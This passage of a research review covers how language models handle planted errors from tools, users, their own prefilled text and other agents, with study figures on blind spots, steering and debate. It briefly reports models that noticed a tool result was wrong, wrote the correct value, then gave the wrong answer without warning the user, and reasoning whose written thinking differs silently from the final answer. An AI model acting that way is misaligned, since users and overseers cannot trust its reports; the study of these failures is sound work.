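| Web search, factual questions | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent, summaries of documents | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor, arithmetic | A number up to twice or down to half the right size, with the wrong sign in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

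The last column is more worrying. A model that can't answer a question has to rely on its tools, but here the models gave up answers they could have got right. Deferring to web search may be sensible if the fact could have changed, but the rate was above 50 percent even for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing altered search results.

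The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because the four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the problems without a tool but accepted the wrong result in 49 to 60 percent of those they could solve. This behaviour is not inevitable, since Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 8.3 percent of the wrong results overall and Muse Glimmer-30B accepted 4.9 percent.

The subagent task is the closest to the warehouse example. The subagent returned a five-sentence summary of a paper or novel without the text, so the parent could only check the summary against what it had learned in training. Models accepted more false claims about papers published after their training. In a separate test with questions about long documents, they accepted 94.7 percent of the false claims in a subagent's report.

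Yang and colleagues also tested four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on some of the search questions. All four accepted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they accepted 33 to 40 percent. The researchers did not test newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

When models accepted a wrong search or code result, they warned the user in only 4.2 percent of final answers, and most of those warnings came from Muse. But the models had often noticed a conflict. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned one in 88 to 96 percent of the cases where they accepted a wrong result from the code executor, and in 64 to 73 percent they wrote down the correct value before giving the wrong one as their answer.

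Instructions helped less than Sun's disclaimer had helped GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results by using the tools again. Acceptance of wrong results fell from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for the code executor, from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search and from 39.0 to 35.2 percent for the subagent. Accuracy did not fall when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced acceptance further for search and the subagent. But it also made them doubt correct results, and their accuracy with a correct subagent fell from 68.1 to 63.7 percent.

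Using a tool again helps only if the second result is more reliable than the first. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), on AI agents that analyse data, therefore keeps separate counts of models that accept a wrong result without checking it and models that check it but still accept it. In some of its tests, the check is corrupted too.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also finds that agents with persistently misleading tools can do worse than agents that get no tool results. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a similar effect with advice. They asked models to find the highest reward on a map and showed them every path and reward, so the models had all the information they needed to ignore bad advice. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 153 of 192 attempts without advice, but in only 127 when the prompt also recommended a route to a smaller reward. Cohere's Command A fell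 from 136 to 100.

The damage seems to be smaller when models work with images. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool result turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 percent). That figure is uncertain because a model labelled which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its labels disagreed on 35 percent of the cases.

### The same error from a tool or a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether models trust tools more than people, which these figures don't measure. They gave six models the same wrong content in three ways: as the result of a tool call, as information from the user, and as background text in the prompt. The table shows how often the models accepted it.

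| Content | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Subagent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference for search results and summaries but an enormous difference for code output. This may be because a model does the sum itself when the user gives it a number, but not when it has just written and run a program. However, the three conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use, so trust may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a test like Sun's, with a "calculator result" typed into the prompt, could make a current model look much better at catching errors than it is with real tools.

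Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. In one example, the model is told that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. All nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong number if it came from a tool than if it came from the user. After adjusting for other factors, the odds were about 3 times as high for the model with the smallest difference and more than 100 times as high for the one with the largest.

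The name of the tool hardly mattered, but every model was more likely to adopt the number when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. The models had no evidence that the user had used a calculator, so they were responding to a claim anyone could make. In the warehouse, a child that writes "the inventory system shows 460" could be more persuasive than one that writes "I think it's 460", even if it never opened the system.

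Models may therefore have separate tendencies to trust sources and to agree with users. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) also argues that the two are not interchangeable. Its prompts attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The prompts also differed in wording and in where the claim appeared, so the researchers tested those two differences separately.

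Like Zhang and colleagues, Kawada and Kellis found a gap between judging an answer and using it. On logic problems, the models they tested adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers that the models had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. These answers came from outside the models, so a model can recognise an error and still use it even when it has no earlier answer of its own to defend.

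### The same error in the model's own response

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; revised 2026) is the most direct test of whether models overlook their own errors. It puts the same wrong answer either in the user's message or, by prefilling, in the model's response. In Tsui's example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 = 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its response without a correction when the error was in its own.

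Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning on three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school arithmetic problems with mistakes planted in the solutions. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had actually made.

The "blind spot" compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

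blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own response, and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own response. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7 percent when it was in its own response, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427 / 0.997 = 0.572, or about 57 percent. Its blind spot was 33 percent on the arithmetic problems and 34 percent on the harder ones, for an average of 41.4 percent across the three sets.

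The 14 open models had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. The table shows their average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in a model's own response.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | Error in the model's response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
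| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

So most of the models could correct these errors but usually didn't when the errors were in their own text. But the formula can make a modest difference look large. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 18.1 percent of errors in the user's message and 2.0 percent of those in its own response, a difference of 16 percentage points that the formula turns into a blind spot of 89 percent.

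Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, from 64.5 to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. One possible reason is that the planted text can look like a finished response. After "The answer is 3," the model may stop without reconsidering. "Wait" makes it continue and also suggests that something is wrong. All three words signal a change of direction, so comparing them doesn't show how much each effect contributes. Every problem contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

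### Training data and steering

Tsui attributes this to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. The training examples for ordinary chat models are mostly polished answers. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. In five collections for ordinary models, at least half of the examples contained none of these words. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning examples are also much longer, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

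A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent on average. On school arithmetic, it recovered from 36.3 percent of the errors in its own response, up from 1.9 percent. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself. But part of the reduction came from the model correcting fewer errors in the user's message (55.6 percent on the same problems, down from 65.2), which makes the blind spot smaller by definition. Reasoning models, which train on many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

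Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity at the end of the error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's response.
2. Calculate the average difference between the two recordings.
3. Put the error in the model's response and shift the activity by that difference, so that it looks more as if the error had come from the user.

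Changing a model's internal activity like this is called steering. On school arithmetic, moderate steering raised Llama's recovery rate from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while an equally large shift in a random direction left it at 1.9 percent. Steering with the difference Tsui measured on arithmetic problems also raised recovery on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small. With very strong steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new response before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message rather than continuing its own.

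Steering is therefore good evidence that these models represent whose turn the error is in and that this affects whether they correct it. It doesn't explain the whole blind spot, since with steering Llama still recovered far less often than the 65.2 percent it reached when the error was actually in the user's message. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it barely moved the models' activity in the direction Tsui found.

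### Where the text is, or who is said to have written it

In Tsui's experiment, an error in the model's response, unlike one in the user's message, appears to be the model's own work and is in a response the model is still writing. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the error's role in the conversation, not about authorship.

To isolate the effect of authorship, Satla and Nagaraj kept a proposed answer in the same place in the prompt and changed only whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, another assistant or nobody. Across 40 model versions, an answer received a rating about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself.

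Whether a wrong answer carried the model's own name or another assistant's had almost no effect on whether the model corrected it. In one comparison, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, which leaves open whether the label would matter for harder errors. Satla and Nagaraj then used 60 reasoning questions on which models did make mistakes. In the original group of 18 versions, final answers were 0.1 percentage points more accurate when the wrong proposal carried the model's own name. The differences in two further groups were 1.5 and 0.2 points in the same direction, and all three were small enough to be due to chance.

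Together, the two experiments suggest that telling a model "you wrote this" has much less effect on whether it corrects an error than leaving the text in its unfinished response. In a system of agents, a model that has just written 460 in its reasoning may be more likely to correct it if the system puts the same working into a new message and asks for a check. The results suggest there is little need to hide who wrote the working.

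Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal activity and use a number, ρ, to describe whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades and the model can correct the error; otherwise it persists and the model has a blind spot. They estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models.

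Petrova and Vejsiu assume that a model's own error spreads through its internal activity in this way, while an error from outside enters as fixed text. But Tsui inserted both kinds of error as fixed text, so this assumption cannot explain the blind spot Tsui measured. Petrova and Vejsiu's account of "Wait" also has a problem. They argue that a word triggers correction if its effect on the model is greater than (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ), but they acknowledge that this threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, which is when they say the blind spot occurs. To show that "Wait" passes the threshold, they use a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

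### Errors that models make themselves

The 64.5 percent figure comes from planted errors, most of them in problems that the models could solve. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors in the user's message, the models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. Some of those corrections may have been new solutions that happened to be right.

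Moving a natural error out of the model's own response helps much less than moving a planted one. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2 percent of the planted errors in school arithmetic when they were in the user's message, but no more than about a tenth of its own mathematical errors. The natural errors were often in harder problems, and if a model made a mistake because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it, attributing the mistake to someone else doesn't supply that knowledge. Larger models may recognise more of their own errors, but Tsui did not run this test on them.

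For each problem in their arithmetic experiments, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that a model gave most often on its own. They then gave the model either that answer or another wrong number that was about equally far off, and presented it as coming from a tool or a user. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own usual mistake 65.4 percent of the time and the other numbers 6.4 percent of the time. All nine models adopted their own usual mistakes more often than the other numbers, although the gap was smaller in most of them.

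Tsui suggests that teams of agents could reduce the blind spot, because one agent's output becomes another's input. This should help with slips that the second agent can recognise. But if both agents are copies of the same model, the wrong answer that the first is most likely to report is also the one that the second is most likely to accept.

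## Reasoning models made to continue from bad thoughts

Reasoning models often backtrack, and they had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, which used short errors. Both are reasons to expect them to recover from an inherited error better than other language models do. Other researchers have prefilled reasoning models with anything from one wrong sum to pages of reasoning about a different question, and recovery ranged from almost complete to almost none.

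A reasoning model first writes its thinking, which can run to thousands of words, and then a response to the user. In most of these experiments, the researchers prefill only part of the thinking, so the model can still change its reasoning before it responds.

### Recognising a bad thought and continuing it anyway

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, used four kinds of unhelpful thought:

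- rambling that contains nothing about the problem;
- irrelevant reasoning, such as an answer to a question about photosynthesis when the problem is about algebra;
- misdirecting reasoning, which solves a slightly different problem, such as finding the value of a polynomial at 6 instead of at 8;
- incorrect reasoning about the right problem, written by a small model that often makes mistakes.

The study tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The models first had to judge the thoughts without solving the questions, and the prompt told them what kind of flaw to look for. Most models recognised the first three kinds, and the large ones were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts, but all of them struggled with incorrect reasoning. They approved correct reasoning much more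 reliably than they rejected incorrect reasoning, so they may lean towards approval.

Yang and colleagues then prefilled the models' thinking with the same thoughts. Without them, every model had answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly. All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy, and at worst a model lost 92 percent of its accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most harmful, although the models had recognised them easily. With only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Smaller models also coped better with these short thoughts in two other model families.

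The researchers read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after being made to continue from a short irrelevant thought. In 28, the model carried on with the wrong question. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check a detail of the reasoning it was already following. So a "Wait" in a model's thinking does not show that the model is checking the part that is wrong. In 16 of 30 successes, the model noticed the wrong question during its thinking. In 9, it returned to the right question only in its response, and the other 5 were lucky guesses.

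Telling the models to look for mistakes in their thinking changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, though the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on these. For the other kinds of thought, it raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points. Adding "Wait" helped the ordinary models in Tsui's tests far more.

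Garcia's objection about answer lines applies to some of these results. The full-length thoughts usually end with a final answer, which the model may just repeat. The short irrelevant thoughts stop long before any answer, so the objection does not apply to the finding about larger models.

### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They object that the thoughts in the 2025 experiment had nothing to do with the model's own reasoning, which makes the test resemble an attack on the prompt. They instead let nine open models solve problems in mathematics, science and logic, and kept only problems that all nine got right. They then cut each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, altered it and let the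 same model continue eight times.

The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of some unrelated reasoning. Most models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. Larger models generally did better, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

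Some of the "wrong" steps may have been harmless. In one printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step correctly calls the new number "500 + the original number" and repeats that it is 12 less than nine times the original. The invented facts are a better test, and recovery was high for them too. One of them contradicted the same problem, and the model replied that this was "not quite right" and went back to the problem's wording.

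Von Recum and colleagues also measured how many sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt. The share was about 15 percent in undisturbed reasoning, rose right after an interruption, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its content but removed many of the doubts, and the share in what the models wrote next was about half the usual level. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. In delegated work, a node that tidies up another's reasoning before passing it on may likewise remove the doubts that would have prompted the next node to check.

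Recovery also takes more reasoning. A wrong step made the rest of the reasoning 9 to 32 percent longer in eight of the nine models, and an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made it more than 50 percent longer in all nine.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) helps to explain why the two experiments disagree. Li and Goyal took a fifth of a model's reasoning about one question and inserted it into the model's reasoning about another, either at the very start or at one of four later points. The table shows results for mathematics questions that all 15 models could reliably solve.

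| Model | Average on ordinary mathematics tests | Right answer after the distraction |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The average across all 15 models was 74.9 percent. Mathematical ability was a poor predictor of recovery. Larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones, as in the 2025 experiment, but among the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the smallest recovered least.

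QwQ-32B was close to perfect in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues but recovered only 79.7 percent of the time in Li and Goyal's. The unrelated openings in the earlier experiment were a sentence or two on topics such as bias in machine learning, which are easy to tell apart from a mathematics problem. Li and Goyal used much longer passages in the model's own style, many of them presumably about similar problems. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had a further disadvantage because they had written nothing about their own question before the bad thought began. Reasoning models therefore seem able to recover from a small disruption to work they have already started. They seem much less reliable when the text they are given sets the direction from the start, as it does when a node in delegated work receives a half-finished solution.

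A model that resists bad reasoning may still be unable to use good reasoning. For each of ten models, Li and Goyal took problems that the model could almost never solve alone and gave it correct partial solutions from stronger models. Even with this help, none of the ten solved more than 9.2 percent of the mathematics problems they had in common.

### Wrong thinking, right answer

A model can also recover after its thinking has ended. Phan and colleagues prefilled the thinking of four models with the start of a solution, written by GPT-5 and ending at its first wrong calculation. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text adds 3 and 4 to get 6. One of the DeepSeek-R1 models continued from there and concluded in its thinking that she makes $20. In its response it went through the problem again, added 3 and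 4 to get 7, and correctly answered $18 without mentioning the $20.

The DeepSeek-R1 models usually recovered this way on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, instead corrected the error openly in 42.7 percent of GSM8K problems and 81.9 percent of problems from MATH500, a harder collection.

Phan and colleagues varied the experiment to test whether the models had remembered the answers or solved the problems afresh. The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer on GSM8K after wrong thinking in different versions of the test.

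| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Problems rewritten with new numbers and names | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question removed from the prompt | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Response must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| "Wait" added to the thinking | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
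| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

The second row rules out memory as the main explanation, because the models could not have seen the new answers. The next two rows are meant to rule out the models solving the problem again, but they do so only partly. In the printed example, the thinking still contains the question's numbers (16 eggs, three, four and $2), so the model can solve the problem from those even after the question is removed. A model can also begin with "Based on my thinking above" and then redo the calculation.

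The last row suggests that fresh solutions are common. When the thinking ended right after the error, Qwen3-4B answered 80.5 percent of the problems correctly. When it could keep thinking, it got about 63 percent right, counting both open and silent corrections. Further thinking apparently gave it more chances to build on the mistake.

In the warehouse example, this is like a parent that writes 520 in its notes and 540 in its report. A node that receives only the report gets the right total. But somebody who reads the notes to check the work would find the wrong total, with no sign that the parent had rejected it.

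### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection in the models' internal activity. They recorded the activity while a model wrote its response, both after planted errors from which it silently recovered and after correct thinking of its own. The average difference is what they call the critique vector:

*v* = (average activity in silent recoveries) − (average activity after correct thinking).

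They then steered the models by adding a multiple of *v* to the models' activity. The words most closely associated with the vector included "Wait", "However", "wrongly" and "Nope". On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding *v* raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent. On one test of finding errors in other people's solutions, adding *v* raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1 to 4. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

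So the vector influences whether models check a calculation. It may partly work by making them more likely to reject any solution, right or wrong, since it sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct ones. The overall gains in accuracy suggest that this is only part of the effect.

It is less clear that the vector reflects a model detecting the error before it redoes the sum. The researchers averaged the activity over the whole response, by which time the model had usually written the correct calculation. A classifier trained on the same activity correctly labelled nearly all silent recoveries, but it also labelled about two thirds of the failures as recoveries, so it was responding partly to the planted error itself. A second classifier, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recoveries from failures well, but the difference it picked up could come as easily from writing the correct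 calculation as from detecting the error.

### Why natural errors survive

Silent recovery is much rarer when nobody plants an error. Phan and colleagues found that R1-8B gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 1.9 percent of ordinary GSM8K problems, and no other model exceeded 0.5 percent on either collection. These are shares of all problems, and in most of them the thinking was right, so there was nothing to recover from. When the thinking was wrong, R1-8B recovered in about 11 percent of cases (1.9 of 17.5) and the other models in 0 to 9 percent. These rates are still far below the 55 percent or more that the DeepSeek-R1 models achieved with planted errors.

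As in Tsui's experiments, much of this gap probably arises because natural errors tend to occur in harder problems, where a fresh attempt may fail the same way. Unlike planted errors, natural errors are also counted only if the model failed to catch them, because when it corrects a slip, its thinking ends up correct.

But errors of the same type can still be harder to notice when they arise naturally. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, when they tried to teach models to correct themselves. They trained three models of about a billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the examples, they planted up to four errors, each followed by an admission of a mistake and the right step. They trained a second version of each model on correct examples only and collected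 the errors it made. They then gave the first version unfinished work that ended in either a planted error or one of these natural errors.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, where recognition held up best, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors, compared with 99 percent of the planted ones. Its output often flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

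In multiplication, the method of planting errors could reproduce most natural ones. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted versions of each step where a natural error had occurred, and for 95 to 99 percent of the natural errors, at least one version matched exactly. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise planted errors but not the mistakes the models themselves tend to make in a particular context. A natural error is a step that a similar model was likely to produce at that point, whereas a random change often produces an unlikely step. Kawada and Kellis's finding that models readily adopt their own usual mistakes is consistent with this.

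These were very small models on simple tasks, and larger reasoning models learn to correct themselves by practising on their own attempts. Still, a detection rate measured with planted errors probably overstates how often a model would catch errors sent by a child of the same model family.

### Errors that lead nowhere

Natural errors in a model's thinking often do no harm because the final answer doesn't depend on them, whether or not the model detects them. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, turned 1,260 pieces of model reasoning into graphs that show which earlier steps each step uses. They had a language model judge whether the steps in mathematics and science problems were valid. In reasoning models, 79.6 percent of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0 percent fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong answer.

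Most of the unconnected errors were on paths that the model tried and abandoned. The parent in the warehouse might make a mistake while counting the bottles by shelf, then switch to counting by crate, so the mistake would not affect its answer even if it went undetected. Among errors that reached the final answer, about 70 percent (14.4 of 20.4) led to a wrong one, so the low overall rate gives little reassurance about a subanswer that the parent has to use.

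The models corrected some steps as they reasoned. In each piece of reasoning, they checked a recent step about 19 times and a complete answer about 6 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the judge rated 64 percent of the original steps and 84 percent of the replacements as right. The corrections helped on average, but many replaced steps that were already right. The models' comments on steps were also a limited guide to which ones were right. Steps they commented on favourably were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those they commented on unfavourably.

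The 79.6 percent figure depends on an automatic procedure for finding the connections, and any connection it misses can make an error look unused. The procedure scored 0.65 out of 1 for finding and labelling connections in reasoning that people had annotated by hand. Lee and colleagues also found that the connections in the text did not match a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model, so an error with no visible role in the answer may still have affected it.

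### Finding errors in long reasoning

A model later in a pipeline may have to judge another model's reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the errors that people had marked in 1,236 long pieces of reasoning. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did worse than the small GPT-4o mini, and DeepSeek-R1 was 36 percent worse at criticising its own reasoning than at criticising other models' reasoning. In about two thirds of the cases where a model reconsidered its work, doing so did not help it reach the right answer.

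Those models date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning models have improved, at least on shorter material. Von Recum and colleagues report that on five sets of reasoning problems where a model must find the first wrong step, GPT-4 scored 17 to 62 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 64 to 92 percent.

Noticing that reasoning has been altered is a separate matter, and newer models still do badly at it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the chains of thought and warned the models of possible changes. The models were usually only a little better than chance at telling which had been altered, and they did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. On many questions, they could not reliably tell when the whole second half of the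 reasoning was missing. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

When Napa and colleagues told the models that an irrelevant step had been inserted, the models located it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases. They located removed or paraphrased steps in only a few percent. Because a paraphrase is not a mistake, these results are weak evidence of whether models notice errors. They do suggest that models in prefilling experiments rarely realise they are in one, so suspicion of a test is less likely to explain the results of those experiments. They also suggest that a parent that relies on its own notes may not notice if another program has shortened or rewritten them.

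### Better repairs, or answers that do not need the thinking

High recovery rates could mean that reasoning models have become good at repairing their reasoning, or that their answers depend less on the written reasoning than they appear to. Both explanations have evidence, on different kinds of problem.

Repair is the better explanation where the correction appears in the thinking. Qwen3-4B openly corrected most planted errors on MATH500, and the models that von Recum and colleagues interrupted typically expressed doubt and then returned to the problem. Irrelevant thoughts also did a lot of damage in the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Goyal, so the models' answers cannot generally be independent of their thinking.

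The results for the DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K fit the other explanation better, because the problems are easy enough to solve in the response alone and cutting the thinking short after the error did not lower accuracy. Adding "Wait" also made silent recoveries much rarer on GSM8K, partly because the models then corrected more errors openly. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar trade-off in older models, where conditions that increased open recoveries tended to reduce silent ones. On MATH500, however, "Wait" made silent recoveries slightly more common.

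Garcia's first control could separate the two explanations by planting errors only in problems that a model can solve with its thinking but not without it. If the model still recovered silently on those problems, that would be much stronger evidence that it had detected the error. Until someone runs this control, a high recovery rate on easy problems is weak evidence that a parent will notice a wrong subanswer when it cannot redo the work.

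None of these prefilling experiments includes the strongest closed models. Napa and colleagues expect such models to be the best at detecting changes, but could not test them because their developers do not let users write part of the model's thinking. Outsiders can still plant an error in a tool result, which enters the thinking of any model that uses tools while it reasons. But the planted text is identifiable as tool output, so this does not test how the model responds to a mistake that looks like its own.

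## Errors passed along chains of AI agents

The blind spot that Tsui measured should matter less when one model call sends its answer to another as a message. But in a chain of AI agents (models with assigned roles, such as "analyst" or "reviewer"), the receiver may have only that message to work from, and its output becomes the next agent's input.

### Four outcomes when an agent revises an answer

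Nilayam and colleagues sort what an agent does with an earlier answer into four cases:

- the answer was right and the agent kept it;
- the answer was wrong and the agent kept it (acceptance);
- the answer was wrong and the agent replaced it with the right one (correction);
- the answer was wrong and the agent replaced it with another wrong one (miscorrection).

In a fifth case, the agent replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues count this as miscorrection and put it at under 2 percent of changed answers.

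They tested five models on GSM8K, AIME problems, the harder problems in MATH500, and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), though not every model took every test. In the debates, three copies of a model answered a question, saw one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In a second procedure, a single agent reviewed its own answer once. The table shows the debate results.

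| Model and test | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MATH500 | 13.4% | 80.3% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH500 | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
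| gpt-oss-120b, MATH500 | 3.1% | 73.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH500 | 1.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

The first column shows what Nilayam and colleagues count as detection, as a share of all answers, right and wrong. This share tends to rise on harder tests because more answers are wrong. GPT-4.1 changed more than twice as many answers on AIME as on MATH500, but relative to the number of wrong answers in the first round, it changed 33 percent on AIME and 38 percent on MATH500. By the same rough measure, Gemini changed about 6 percent on both of its tests, so the two models still differ.

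The second column looks alarming, and Nilayam and colleagues conclude from it that extra agents or rounds cannot improve accuracy. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another costs nothing:

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of right answers spoiled.

On AIME, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 431 times. About 68 of those changes were corrections and 84 percent of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose by 8.5 points. Most of the gain came right after the agents first saw one another's answers. Nilayam and colleagues attribute this to majority voting, which produces the correct answer if two of the three agents get it right.

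The nine-point loss of the smallest model is harder to explain. Nilayam and colleagues note that it made about 15 times as many miscorrections as corrections, but wrong answers that stay wrong cannot lower accuracy. If under 2 percent of its 426 changes had made a right answer wrong, the model would have lost at most 8 right answers and gained 27, so its accuracy should have gone up.

The self-correction results suggest that models replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the 2 percent figure implies. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers in about 580 attempts, correcting 43. Its accuracy still fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers, so it must have lost about 55 right ones. At most 35 or so of these losses could be due to answers in a form the scoring program could not read, since such answers made up less than 6 percent of attempts. GPT-4.1 therefore replaced at least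 20 right answers with wrong ones, or about 16 percent of its changes. The smallest model probably did the same, which would explain its loss.

The scheme is still useful for classifying responses, but these experiments don't closely resemble delegated work. They compare each agent's answer with its own previous answer, whereas an agent later in a chain receives an answer from another agent.

### When a message replaces a right answer

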